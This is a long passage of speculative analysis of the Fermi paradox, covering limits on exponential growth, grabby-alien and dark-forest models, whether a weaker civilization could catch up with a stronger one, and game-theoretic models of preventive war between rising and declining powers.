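The dates depend heavily on the growth rate. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner used a rate of 7%, typical of Western economies at the time, and expected waste heat to warm the Earth by 1 °C by about 2050. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) redid the calculation with worldwide growth of 2% to 2.6% and found that waste heat would become a substantial part of climate change only around 2260.

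A planet-bound civilization could still become very dangerous before it reached the heat limit. The energy use that causes 6 °C of warming is about 10¹⁶ watts, or 3 × 10²³ joules a year, roughly the usual estimate for the energy of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Technology can also improve after energy use stops growing. Over those 75 years, energy use grew sixfold while the world economy grew 14-fold.

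### Why expansion at light speed is too slow

A civilization could avoid overheating its planet by moving into space, but exponential growth would soon outrun its ships. Suppose it occupies a sphere of radius X, and its energy supply is proportional to the number of stars inside, and so to X³. The supply's percentage growth rate is then

3(dX/dt)/X ≤ 3c/X

because the edge of the sphere cannot move faster than light, c. Growth at a rate r is therefore possible only until X reaches 3c/r. That is 130 light-years for growth of 2.3% a year, and 300 light-years for 1%.

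The engineer Colin McInnes called this boundary the "light cage". *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) reports his calculation that a population that starts on Earth, grows by 1% a year and keeps a constant density reaches the boundary after 8,000 years. If its ships travel at 1% of light speed, the boundary is 3 light-years away, closer than the nearest star, and the population still takes about 6,700 years to reach it. Energy use reaches its limit sooner because it has less room to grow. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would require all the starlight within 130 light-years after roughly 1,750 years.

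After that, the energy supply can grow at most with the cube of time. The equation for self-reinforcing growth gives the same curve when r is ⅔, and the percentage growth rate keeps falling. After a thousand years of expansion at light speed it is 0.3% a year, and after a million years it is 0.0003%. The civilization could keep expanding for billions of years.

### Hart and Tipler's inference

Even slow expansion would fill a galaxy in a small fraction of its age. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart imagined a civilization that sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, whose colonies later send out their own. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) quotes his estimate that, if the ships travelled at a tenth of light speed and the colonies never paused, they would cross most of the Milky Way within 650,000 years. Other estimates range from 1 million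 to 100 million years, and the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old. Since nobody has arrived, Hart concluded that the galaxy contains no other advanced civilization.

The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by removing the need for colonists. A civilization could send a single machine that builds copies of itself from the material around another star and sends them to other stars. The civilization would have to build only the first machine itself.

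Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983, in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". According to Berezin's (2018) summary in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, they argued that any intelligent species would see where unrestrained growth leads, limit its own growth, and try to destroy any other life that did not do the same.

One weakness of this reply, which *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) points out, is that everyone in a civilization must agree not to expand, because a single decision to launch one self-replicating spacecraft is enough to start expansion. Sagan and Newman answered that restraint would be enforced, but the enforcers would have to find every such launch in time. The galaxy they describe is also unsafe, because its older civilizations carry out preventive strikes against newcomers that grow too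 fast.

Berezin sides with Tipler and suggests that the first civilization to expand destroys all the others, probably without noticing, much as builders destroy an anthill. Humans would then be the first, since otherwise they would not exist. Like Tipler's argument, this depends on the assumption that some civilization eventually expands without limit.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg extended Hart and Tipler's inference to other galaxies in their 2013 paper "Eternity in six hours". They imagined a civilization that takes apart the planet Mercury to build a Dyson sphere, then uses the power to launch self-replicating probes towards every galaxy it can reach. The title refers to the time the Sun takes to produce enough energy for the launches, an amount equal to about 14 billion years of humanity's present energy use. Civilizations in millions of other galaxies could have reached the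 Milky Way by now in the same way, so explaining why none arose in this galaxy is not enough to account for their absence. The plan does not require lasting growth, since it would still work if the civilization collapsed the day after the launch.

### If growth stops

The simplest explanation for why we see no alien civilizations is that they are rare, either because intelligent life seldom arises or because it soon destroys itself. If it seldom arises, we cannot infer from their absence how long growth lasts. If it soon destroys itself, growth usually ends early, though perhaps only after a civilization has acquired very destructive weapons.

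Haqq-Misra and Baum propose instead that exponential growth is unsustainable, so every civilization either switches to slower growth or collapses. They cite human examples of both. The !Kung San of the Kalahari lived for a long time without expanding, while Easter Island is their example of a society that collapsed because it exhausted its resources. In 2024, however, J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues analysed the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950 and found no sign of a population collapse in the 1600s, which casts doubt on the second example.

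The limits set by heat and light speed support Haqq-Misra and Baum's premise, but that premise does not fully explain the silence. To settle 100 billion star systems in 100 million years, a civilization would have to double its number of colonies once every 2.7 million years. Growth that slow is sustainable by almost any standard, so the premise explains the silence only if slow-growing civilizations also stay near home. They might, or they might have sent probes that nobody has found. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that a probe up to about 10 metres across could be orbiting in the asteroid belt undetected.

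Civilizations may stop growing because they have enough. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, describes 2024 work by Ravi Kopparapu of NASA and colleagues, who modelled a planet where 30 billion people all live well on solar power. These people would need far less energy than their planet receives as sunlight. Even if each used as much energy as an American does today, about 9 kilowatts, the total would be less than 0.2% of the sunlight falling on Earth. Kopparapu and colleagues therefore doubt that a civilization would build Dyson spheres or spread across a galaxy.

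This argument is persuasive about how much energy people need to live comfortably, but AI systems could use any amount, and a stable human population would not limit their number. The explanation also has to hold for every group within every civilization, which is a difficulty for Sagan and Newman's appeal to restraint as well.

### Grabby aliens

Growth may instead have continued, but too far away for anyone on Earth to see. Robin Hanson, who also modelled economic history as a series of jumps, developed this idea with three co-authors in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). They define "grabby" civilizations as ones that expand steadily, visibly change the regions they occupy and never die out on their own. No independent civilization like ours can arise in a region they already hold.

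The model tries to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early. If evolution has to complete n "hard steps", each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing all of them within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If n is 6, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so nearly all civilizations ought to appear far in the future. Grabby aliens would explain our early arrival by setting a deadline, because once they have filled the universe, no other civilization can arise in empty space.

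The model has three parameters:

- **The power n.** Hanson and colleagues estimate it from the history of life on Earth, including how soon life appeared and how long the planet will remain habitable. Their middle estimate is 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
- **The timescale k.** The chance that a grabby civilization has arisen in a given region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another has got there first. They estimate k by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilizations begin.
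- **The expansion speed s.** They infer that it is more than half the speed of light, because nobody has seen a grabby civilization. Slower ones would cover large areas of the sky, many of them bigger than the full moon. Those that expand at nearly light speed arrive soon after their own light, so few observers ever see one coming.

With these estimates, grabby civilizations arise about once per million galaxies and already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants expand too, they will meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

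The puzzle is less striking if planets around small stars are unsuitable for advanced life. When Hanson and colleagues assume that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, and keep n at 6, humans are among the earliest tenth or so of civilizations, which is only mildly surprising. They think such a strict limit is unlikely, partly because advanced life might arise on ocean worlds. Their estimate of expansion speed also depends on grabby civilizations being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry could spread through a region without changing its appearance much, so an empty-looking sky does not rule out expansion. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility, in which case the speed could be lower and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky.

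The model gives little reason to expect quieter civilizations nearby. If grabby civilizations develop from quiet ones that last a million years on average, astronomers should expect at least one quiet civilization to be active in our galaxy now only if there are more than 10 million quiet civilizations for every grabby one. In that case, humanity's chance of ever expanding would be less than one in 10 million.

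An expanding civilization can harm its neighbours without attacking them. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if a civilization can see another one expanding, it has almost certainly lost part of the space it could have occupied. Two such neighbours in different parts of the sky could enclose it completely.

### A short period of visibility

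Accelerating technology might itself cause the silence. The astronomer Michael Garrett models this possibility in a paper of July 2026. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, assumes that a civilization's level of technology K grows exponentially at a rate α. Below a level K_min, its signals are too weak to detect at interstellar distances. Above K_max, it uses technology that human instruments cannot recognise. The time it spends between the two levels is

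τ = (1/α) ln(K_max/K_min)

Garrett takes K_max to be a million times K_min, which is about 20 doublings.

| Growth | Doubling time | Detectable for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 100 years | 2,000 years |
| Late 20th century | 25 years | 500 years |
| Early AI era | 5 years | 100 years |
| Driven by superhuman AI | Less than 1 year | Less than about 20 years |

A search is therefore likely to miss the fastest-growing civilizations. Earth has partly moved out of the range that most searches cover. Until about 1990 it sent out powerful analogue broadcasts in narrow frequency bands, but it now relies on huge numbers of weak digital devices.

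The argument works well for radio signals but less well for energy. If energy use grew along with technology at a rate of 1 per year, it would match the Sun's output in about 31 years, and the civilization would become easier to see. Garrett recommends searching for waste heat because it does not depend on which technology produces it. So a civilization disappears from view only if its technology keeps advancing while its energy use stays modest. Garrett also acknowledges that automatic beacons and other large structures could outlast this period.

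If the model is right, it strongly supports the third premise, that a civilization can cross the harm threshold before its neighbours can respond. Suppose a civilization 100 light-years away doubles its technology every five years. By the time its light reaches Earth, its technology has doubled 20 more times and is about a million times more advanced than it appears.

### Which explanations leave a neighbour dangerous

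The explanations agree about what astronomers should see, but they disagree about growth and about the danger that a neighbour poses.

| Explanation | What happens to growth | Danger to a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life seldom arises | Unknown | Low, because of distance |
| Civilizations destroy themselves | Ends early | Brief, but possibly serious |
| Growth is unsustainable | Slows down or collapses | Possible, if growth first crosses the harm threshold |
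| Energy use levels off by choice | Energy levels off, but technology may not | Possible |
| Older civilizations enforce restraint | Stops under threat of attack | High for any civilization that grows |
| Grabby aliens | Continues for billions of years at a falling rate | Certain in the end, but remote |
| Short period of visibility | Stays fast, out of sight | High, with little warning |

The silence cannot choose among these because each of them predicts it. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Comparing hypotheses H₁ and H₂,

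P(H₁ | silence)/P(H₂ | silence) = [P(silence | H₁)/P(silence | H₂)] × [P(H₁)/P(H₂)]

If both make silence nearly certain, the fraction in the first square brackets is about 1, and the silence barely changes the odds. It is strong evidence, though, against the idea that civilizations are common and usually spread visibly. That conclusion needs some care, because people could not have evolved on a planet that an expanding civilization had already taken over. Anyone able to ask the question would find an empty neighbourhood, even if many other places had been overrun.

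The dark forest argument, in which civilizations hide for fear of attack, also predicts silence, but silence supports it no more than it supports the other explanations.

Searches for waste heat can at least test for the most visible forms of growth. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argued for searching for galaxies that give off unusual amounts of infrared light. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues reported the project's results for about 100,000 galaxies. They found none in which a civilization was turning more than 85% of the starlight into heat. They would have missed a civilization that used a thousandth of its galaxy's starlight, which is still the power of a hundred million Suns.

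## The "technological explosion" in Liu Cixin's dark forest

According to the dark forest argument, we have found no sign of other civilizations because they are all hiding. Each fears being destroyed, since any civilization that detects another should destroy it. The name comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second novel in a trilogy by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. Most of the argument had appeared earlier in fiction and astronomy, but Liu gave accelerating technology a new role in it. In his universe, even a very strong civilization has to fear a weak one around another star, because the weak one might overtake it within a few centuries.

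### From two axioms to a first strike

Early in the novel, a retired astrophysicist, Ye Wenjie, suggests that the sociologist Luo Ji should found a science of "cosmic sociology". She thinks it would be simpler than human sociology, because at interstellar distances each civilization, however complicated, shrinks to a point. Liu (2015), in *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, has her state two axioms:

1. "Survival is the primary need of civilization."
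2. "Civilization continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant."

She adds that Luo Ji will need two more concepts, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining them. He works them out later in the book.

The chain of suspicion concerns intentions. As Zhang (2024) explains in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, civilization A cannot tell whether civilization B is benevolent or malicious. Nor can A tell whether B thinks A is benevolent, or whether B thinks that A thinks B is benevolent, and so on without end. Two peaceful civilizations can therefore still fear each other. People on Earth can often end such suspicion by talking, but an answer to a question sent to a planet 50 light-years away would take a century to arrive, and a malicious civilization would send the same friendly answer as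 a peaceful one.

The technological explosion concerns a civilization's abilities. Luo Ji points out that humans developed modern technology in about 300 years, on a planet where life has existed for billions of years, and that other species might do it faster. A message from a stronger civilization might set off the explosion by showing the weaker one what is possible. He concludes that the universe resembles a dark forest full of armed hunters, where a hunter who finds anyone else can only shoot.

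Without the technological explosion, a strong civilization could ignore a weak one. A neighbour is dangerous only if it is both willing and able to attack, and a Stone Age people 50 light-years away could not attack, however hostile it was. Only civilizations at nearly the same level would have to fear each other, and such pairs should be rare. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) note in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* that humans have had radio for only about a century, so any civilization they meet is probably far older. If the ages of civilizations were spread evenly over ten million years, two of them would have about a one in 5,000 chance of being within a thousand years of each other in age.

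The axioms also prove less than Ye Wenjie implies. Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, shows by counterexample that civilizations could satisfy both of them and live in peace, if they could verify one another's intentions, if someone enforced treaties, if defence were much easier than attack, or if they could communicate quickly. Ou therefore adds five conditions, one of which is the technological explosion, and combines fear of intentions with fear of growth in a single formula:

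threat = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ)

Here p is the chance that a neighbour is already hostile, and γ is the chance that a non-hostile neighbour becomes a deadly threat before anyone can check. If p is zero and γ is 10%, the chance of a threat is still 10%. But Ou points out that this assumes every civilization that becomes able to destroy another is willing to do so. France could devastate Britain with nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone in Britain worries about it. Luo Ji would answer that the British know the French far better than any civilization could know another across interstellar space.

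### The age of the target when the strike arrives

Distance gives the technological explosion time to happen. An attacker sees a target d light-years away as it was d years ago, and a strike at a fraction β of the speed of light then takes d/β years to arrive. The target has therefore aged, since the moment the attacker saw, by

delay = d(1 + 1/β) years

An attacker sees a target 50 light-years away as it was 50 years ago, and a strike at half light speed takes another 100 years to arrive, so the total delay is 150 years. If the target's strength doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(150/T) in that time.

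| Distance (light-years) | Delay (years) | Growth if strength doubles every 25 years | Growth if it doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 2.3 times | 8 times |
| 50 | 150 | 64 times | About 33,000 times |
| 100 | 300 | About 4,100 times | About a billion times |

A doubling time of 25 years is close to the recent growth in world energy use, which has doubled roughly every 29 years. Even a beam travelling at light speed would reach the target 50 light-years away a century after the moment the attacker saw, when the target would be 16 times stronger. A strike at a tenth of light speed would arrive 550 years after that moment, when the target would be four million times stronger.

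### Why equal growth never closes the gap

The table leaves out the growth of the attacker. Suppose that both civilizations grow exponentially at the same rate g, and that the newcomer is s years behind the leader. Then at any time t

leader/newcomer = A₀e^(gt) / A₀e^(g(t − s)) = e^(gs)

If two civilizations grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their strengths never changes. If both double in strength every 25 years and the newcomer is 1,000 years behind, the leader is 40 doublings ahead, or about a trillion times stronger. After 150 years, both are 64 times stronger than they were, so the ratio is the same.

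A weapon does not improve in flight, so the fair comparison is between the weapon at launch and the target on arrival. During the 100 years of flight, the newcomer advances 100 years along a path the leader has already travelled, so it is still 900 years behind the weapon when the weapon arrives. If the leader waits five centuries before launching, the gap on arrival will still be 900 years. Only a newcomer less than a century behind the leader could be more advanced than the weapon by the time it arrives.

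That result holds for any growth curve, not just an exponential one, as long as both civilizations follow the same curve. If the curve is hyperbolic, the leader's advantage widens with time, so accelerating technology alone gives the stronger side less reason to fear the weaker one. For Luo Ji's argument to work, the newcomer must grow faster than the leader did, the leader must have stopped growing, or the newcomer must be able to harm the leader while still far behind.

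### A newcomer that grows faster

If the leader is n doublings ahead and doubles every T₁ years, while the newcomer doubles every T₂ years, the newcomer catches up after

n / (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) years

If the leader is 40 doublings ahead and doubles every 25 years, a newcomer that doubles every 20 years needs 4,000 years to catch up. One that doubles every ten years needs 667, one that doubles every five years needs 250, and one that doubles every year needs 42. To overtake within a few centuries, a newcomer must grow several times as fast as the leader and keep this up for about 50 doublings or more.

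In Liu's trilogy, human technology grows faster than that of the more advanced alien invaders, the Trisolarans, because their home is unusually hostile. Their planet has three suns whose erratic motion repeatedly destroys their civilization, so their technology has advanced slowly while human technology has accelerated. The invasion fleet needs more than four centuries to reach Earth, and the Trisolarans calculate that humans will have overtaken them by then, so they send subatomic machines ahead to sabotage research in physics.

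It is harder to find a reason that would apply to civilizations in general. A newcomer whose AI systems had just begun to improve one another might outpace an older civilization for a while, but the older one would presumably have gone through the same stage and kept the gains. A newcomer could also speed up by learning from the older civilization's messages, but this would at most let it catch up, and the older civilization decides what to send.

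A weak civilization might also catch up by luck. Ou adds a random term to each civilization's growth and proves that if this term can be arbitrarily large, as with a bell curve, a weak civilization has some chance of reaching any level. If the term has a maximum, a civilization that starts far enough behind has no chance. Even with a bell curve, the chance may be negligible. If luck typically shifts a civilization by five doublings (one standard deviation) over the period that matters, making up 40 doublings takes luck eight standard deviations above average, and the odds of that are worse than one in a million billion. A civilization that put survival before everything else might take even that risk seriously, but it would then also have to consider equally unlikely disasters that attacking could cause, such as provoking an enemy it had not known about.

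### A leader that has stopped growing

A newcomer does catch up if technology has a ceiling. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), which looks for undramatic answers to the Fermi paradox, suggests that limits on technological development might also affect how much civilizations want to explore the galaxy. If physics sets the same ceiling for everyone, a newcomer 1,000 years behind reaches it about 1,000 years after the leader did, matching the leader but not overtaking it. The leader also has centuries to notice, far longer than the 150-year delay in the example. If the ceiling is too low for interstellar weapons, neither side has anything to fear.

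A leader that stopped growing by choice is more exposed. If its people settled for a comfortable life on modest energy, a more ambitious neighbour could overtake them. But they could presumably start growing again if they saw the danger in time.

In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Chris Reiss and Justin Feng describe a leading civilization that could not see a technological explosion in time. Its people live aboard ships travelling near the speed of light, where one year passes for every 10,000 years elsewhere. They could cross the galaxy within a lifetime, and because everybody they know travels the same way, they would not come home to find their friends long dead. At top speed, the ships travel only five parts in a billion slower than light. Travellers approaching Earth would see events there sped up about 20,000-fold, so 10,000 years of human history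 would take about six months.

For the catch-up calculation, these travellers have almost stopped growing. If their technology doubled every 25 years by their own clocks, it would double only every 250,000 years by Earth's. This slowdown is the clearest physical mechanism for a sudden leap by a weak neighbour, because the neighbour only has to develop at an ordinary pace. Reiss and Feng think it would give the travellers a strong motive to hide and to leave automatic defences that deal with threats as they appear. Such defences would weaken the argument, since machines that stayed at rest could watch Earth, and improve, at the normal rate. Nobody knows whether any civilization would choose to live like this.

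### A low harm threshold

A newcomer does not need to catch up if it can destroy the leader while still far behind. Reiss and Feng's ships would be vulnerable to this. If a ship hit a 100-kilogram object drifting in space, the collision would release about 10²³ joules, comparable to the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Humans have already sent two probes of about 800 kilograms each into interstellar space. The ships could hardly swerve, since at a comfortable acceleration they would move less than 50,000 kilometres sideways in a year of galactic time.

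Even a swerve this small would make an ambush difficult. To be sure of hitting a ship 100 metres wide somewhere within 50,000 kilometres of its expected path, an attacker would have to scatter about a trillion objects. Each could weigh a gram and still hit with the force of 200 megatons of TNT, but together they would weigh a million tonnes. The attacker would also have to know the path in advance, because light that a ship emits a year before it arrives gets there only 0.15 seconds before the ship does.

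In *The Killing Star*, a 1995 novel by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski, aliens wipe out nearly all of humanity with projectiles that travel at close to light speed and that planets cannot dodge. Humans have just learned to build very fast starships, and any such ship can serve as a bomb. The novel justifies the attack with three rules: aliens will put their own survival before ours, a species that dominates its planet will be ruthless when it has to be, and aliens will assume that the first two rules apply to us. These rules resemble the first axiom and chain of suspicion in Liu's novel, published 13 years later. The earlier novel has no technological explosion, because humans have already reached the harm threshold when the aliens attack.

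That threshold may be only a few centuries beyond humanity's present abilities. A projectile of about 20,000 tonnes travelling at half light speed would carry roughly 3 × 10²³ joules, as much as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Launching it would take at least 500 years of the world's present energy use. But if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, one year's supply would be enough after about 270 years. A civilization that looked like present-day Earth from 100 light-years away could therefore be able to launch such a projectile by the time a strike at half light speed reached it. Of the three ways to rescue Luo Ji's argument, this one needs the weakest assumptions.

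The argument still depends on attack staying ahead of defence. If the leader's defences improve along with its other technology, the threshold for harming it rises just as fast, and a newcomer growing at the same rate never reaches it. A projectile sent at half light speed from 50 light-years away arrives 50 years after the light from its launch, so a civilization a trillion times stronger has plenty of time to deflect it. At 99% of light speed, the warning shrinks to six months, and the projectile is much harder to see and stop.

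A civilization can also spread out so that no single strike can destroy it, and an older civilization has had longer to do so. A newcomer is therefore most dangerous to an advanced neighbour that has stayed on its home planet.

### Attackers with other motives

Aliens might destroy one another without any fear of being overtaken. Beginning in 1963, the American writer Fred Saberhagen published stories about the Berserkers, self-copying war machines that outlived the species that built them and went on exterminating all life. In a 1983 article, "The Great Silence", the astronomer and novelist David Brin proposed such machines as a serious answer to the Fermi paradox, under the name "deadly probes". He pointed out that they need to be released only once to silence a galaxy, and that human radio signals might already have alerted them. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) suggests that the machines could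 come from malevolent creators, or from a random fault in one harmless probe that its copies inherited.

Berserkers attack everything they find, whether or not it could ever catch up with them. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, finds it sensible to think, as Brin's generation did, that civilizations might hide because at least one exterminator was at large. He distinguishes this from Liu's stronger claim that extermination is the rational policy for everyone. Only Liu's claim depends on the technological explosion.

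Aliens might also attack to protect other civilizations. Baum and colleagues imagine extraterrestrials who value all civilizations equally, see humans expanding rapidly and destroying other species, and conclude that humanity will one day do the same across the galaxy. These aliens would have reason to strike early, because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Baum and colleagues call this a preemptive strike, but it would be preventive, since the threat is still far off. The aliens could notice humanity by the carbon dioxide it adds to the atmosphere, which changes the spectrum of light from Earth. Because carbon dioxide levels began rising only about two centuries ago, nobody much more than 200 light-years away can have seen the change yet.

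This version avoids the catch-up problem, because the victims the aliens want to protect may be even weaker than humanity. Even steady expansion would be enough of a threat. But the aliens would have to believe that humans cannot change course, and a warning would take far less effort than a war. Baum and colleagues do not estimate how likely the scenario is, and they give reasons for optimism, such as the possibility that aggressive civilizations tend to destroy themselves.

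The two kinds of danger call for opposite precautions. Baum and colleagues think the risk should make humans hesitate to expand. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that humanity should protect itself from hostile aliens by developing AI faster and keeping its economy growing. If Naudé is right about the aliens, growth might enable humanity to defend itself. But growth would also make humanity look more like the expanding civilization that Baum's aliens would want to stop.

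### What an untouched Earth implies

Liu's civilizations stay safe by keeping quiet. Smith objects that space is transparent, so a civilization can find its neighbours without receiving a radio message. Astronomers already study planets around other stars, and a telescope that used the Sun's gravity as a lens might show those planets' mountains and oceans. The strongest civilizations could inspect every star and destroy whatever they found, so silence would protect nobody. If they are hiding too, and build nothing large enough to see, Smith asks who would destroy the others.

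A partial answer is that a civilization could prepare an attack without building anything visible from another star, since a 20,000-tonne projectile is no heavier than a medium-sized cargo ship. A whole inhabited planet is much harder to hide, so attackers in the dark forest might be able to see their targets without being seen.

Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, a sign of life detectable from afar, for more than two billion years. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* concludes that, since no technological civilization has interfered with Earth in that time, such civilizations are either rare or deliberately leaving it alone.

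The technological explosion makes this objection stronger. Suppose, as Luo Ji does, that a species can go from early industry to dangerous technology in 300 years. If a watcher waits for signs of industry and then strikes at half light speed, the strike will arrive in time only if the watcher is within 100 light-years, because the signs take one year to cross each light-year and the strike takes two. Even a strike at light speed would extend the range only to 150 light-years, in a galaxy nearly 90,000 light-years across. A distant civilization that feared explosions would have to sterilize living planets long before they produced any technology, and nobody has done this to Earth.

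Defenders of the dark forest have two replies. The first is that people could only have evolved on a planet that escaped attack, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The second is that the attackers may have left a machine in the solar system to wait until humans reach a particular level of technology, which would cut the delay from centuries to hours. Neither can be ruled out, but the second is inconsistent with Liu's picture of hunters who shoot whatever they come across.

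Karim Jebari, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, draws a more hopeful conclusion in Andrews's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?* He argues that humans can infer from their own survival that any advanced neighbours have chosen not to attack, and that the neighbours can reason the same way from theirs. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford told Andrews that the silence would make sense if a single civilization had decided to destroy every planet with life or technology. This is Brin's scenario, and Earth's survival needs explaining there too. In 2013 Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong calculated that even slowly multiplying Berserkers would very probably have reached Earth already.

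### Disagreement within civilizations and the cost of striking everyone

The argument assumes that each civilization acts as one. The astrophysicist Moiya McTier told Andrews that even cultures on Earth respond to danger differently, so some group on some planet would surely break the silence. Baum and colleagues similarly say that several factions from one planet might contact humanity with different aims.

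Luo Ji answers that a civilization's internal politics and morals make no difference to how it must behave. Zhang compares this to neorealism, a theory of international relations in which all states seek survival under uncertainty, whatever their form of government. Many Chinese readers have applied Luo Ji's theory to international politics, with China as Earth and the United States as Trisolaris. But rival countries can observe each other's factories and weapons tests almost at once, so they have no equivalent of the 150-year delay.

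Disagreement within a civilization weakens the prediction of silence more than the prediction of attack, since one aggressive faction is enough to launch a strike. Liu's defenders can argue that civilizations unable to silence their own dissenters would not survive long, which would leave only the disciplined ones. That argument requires attacks on noisy planets to be common. Earth has survived about a century of leaking radio signals, but this is a poor test so far, because a strike at half light speed could have arrived by now only from within 33 light-years, a region with a few hundred stars.

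A very advanced civilization would have enough energy to destroy everyone else in the galaxy. One strike of 3 × 10²³ joules on each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars would take about two and a half years of the Sun's total output. A civilization with a Dyson sphere could easily supply that, while one at humanity's present level would need five centuries to produce the energy for a single strike. But attackers would also risk retaliation, and any witnesses might learn where they live.

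The greater difficulty is time, because projectiles travelling at half light speed would need up to 175,000 years to cross the galaxy. That is long enough for hundreds of technological explosions of the kind Luo Ji fears, one after another. A civilization therefore could not make itself safe by shooting from home. It would have to station machines at every star, ready to act within days, and so would end up building Berserkers. Those machines would have to copy themselves billions of times without a serious fault, or they might attack the civilization that made them.

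## Preventive war against a rising power, from the early Cold War to aliens

Liu's civilizations attack because they cannot learn one another's intentions. Political scientists have described another cause of preventive war, which can lead two countries to fight even if they understand each other perfectly and would both prefer peace. This section covers countries on Earth first, then civilizations around other stars.

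### Why a promise of restraint may be worthless

War destroys lives and property, so two countries have less to share after fighting than before. Some settlement should therefore leave both better off than a war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason he gave is that countries hide their strength or resolve in the hope of a better deal. The other is the commitment problem: a rising power cannot commit itself to not using its strength later, and no higher authority can hold it to a promise.

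Suppose two countries share the income from a province, worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. The declining country would win with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second. Leaving aside the cost of fighting, an attack now is worth p₁ in each period, or 2p₁ in total. If the declining country keeps the peace, the most the rising one can give it in the first period is the whole income, 1. In the second period the rising country is stronger, and will offer only as much as its rival could expect to win by fighting, p₂. Attacking now therefore pays when

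2p₁ > 1 + p₂, which is the same as p₁ − p₂ > 1 − p₁

If the declining country's current chance of winning, p₁, is 0.9, it attacks when that chance is about to fall by more than 0.1. If its later chance, p₂, is 0.2, an attack is worth 1.8 and peace at most 1.2, so it attacks. If p₂ is 0.85, peace can be worth up to 1.85, so it does not attack.

Since real wars are costly, both countries would do better in the first case if the declining country received nine-tenths of the income in both periods. But once the balance of power had shifted, the rising country would have no reason to keep paying.

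Neither country in this example misjudges the other, and the declining one need not expect an attack. In Fearon's phrase, it "fears the peace" that it will have to accept later. He points out that the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 because it feared the bargaining power Iraq would have if it controlled much more of the world's oil, not because it feared an invasion of America. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies the same reasoning to countries racing to build superhuman AI.

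Fearon also uses the commitment problem to explain part of the crisis of 1914. German leaders saw Russia's army growing and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, which could break up Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but the promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Everyone knew that once Russia was stronger, Austria would have to put up with a bolder Russian policy.

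A rising country can sometimes avoid the problem by giving away part of its new strength. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. A country cannot easily share its growth rate in the same way.

### The cost of war and the pace of the shift

It seems obvious that a costlier war should be less tempting, but this depends on who does better in the bargaining. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes that fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake. If Δ is the fall in the declining country's chance of winning, and both countries care about the future almost as much as the present, an attack pays when

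Δ(1 − d) > d

If a state's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.9 to 0.2, it goes to war now unless the fighting would destroy more than about 41% of what is at stake. If its chance will fall only to 0.85, it goes to war only if the fighting would destroy less than 5%. If war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to make fighting worthwhile.

In this version the declining country makes the offers, so it keeps the benefit of avoiding war. In Fearon's model the rising country makes the demands and can take that benefit. The declining country then bears the losses of a war either way, by fighting now or by making concessions later to avoid one, so the prospect of heavy losses deters it much less.

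Powell concluded that large, rapid shifts in power are what cause wars of this kind. Krainin (2015) showed that slow shifts can cause them too if they go on for long enough. Suppose that the fall from p₁ to p₂ takes k years out of a total of N. Even if the rising country handed over the entire income during those k years, peace would be worth at most k + (N − k)p₂ to its rival, while an immediate attack is worth Np₁. Peace therefore cannot last throughout if

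(N − k)(p₁ − p₂) > k(1 − p₁)

If the fall from 0.9 to 0.2 takes ten years, the new balance has to last only two more years for this to hold, again ignoring the losses from fighting. Krainin's second result is that a shift in power may cause a war only after some delay.

Slow growth can still lead to war, because a neighbour that sees a rival's rise decades ahead has more time to respond and may choose to attack.

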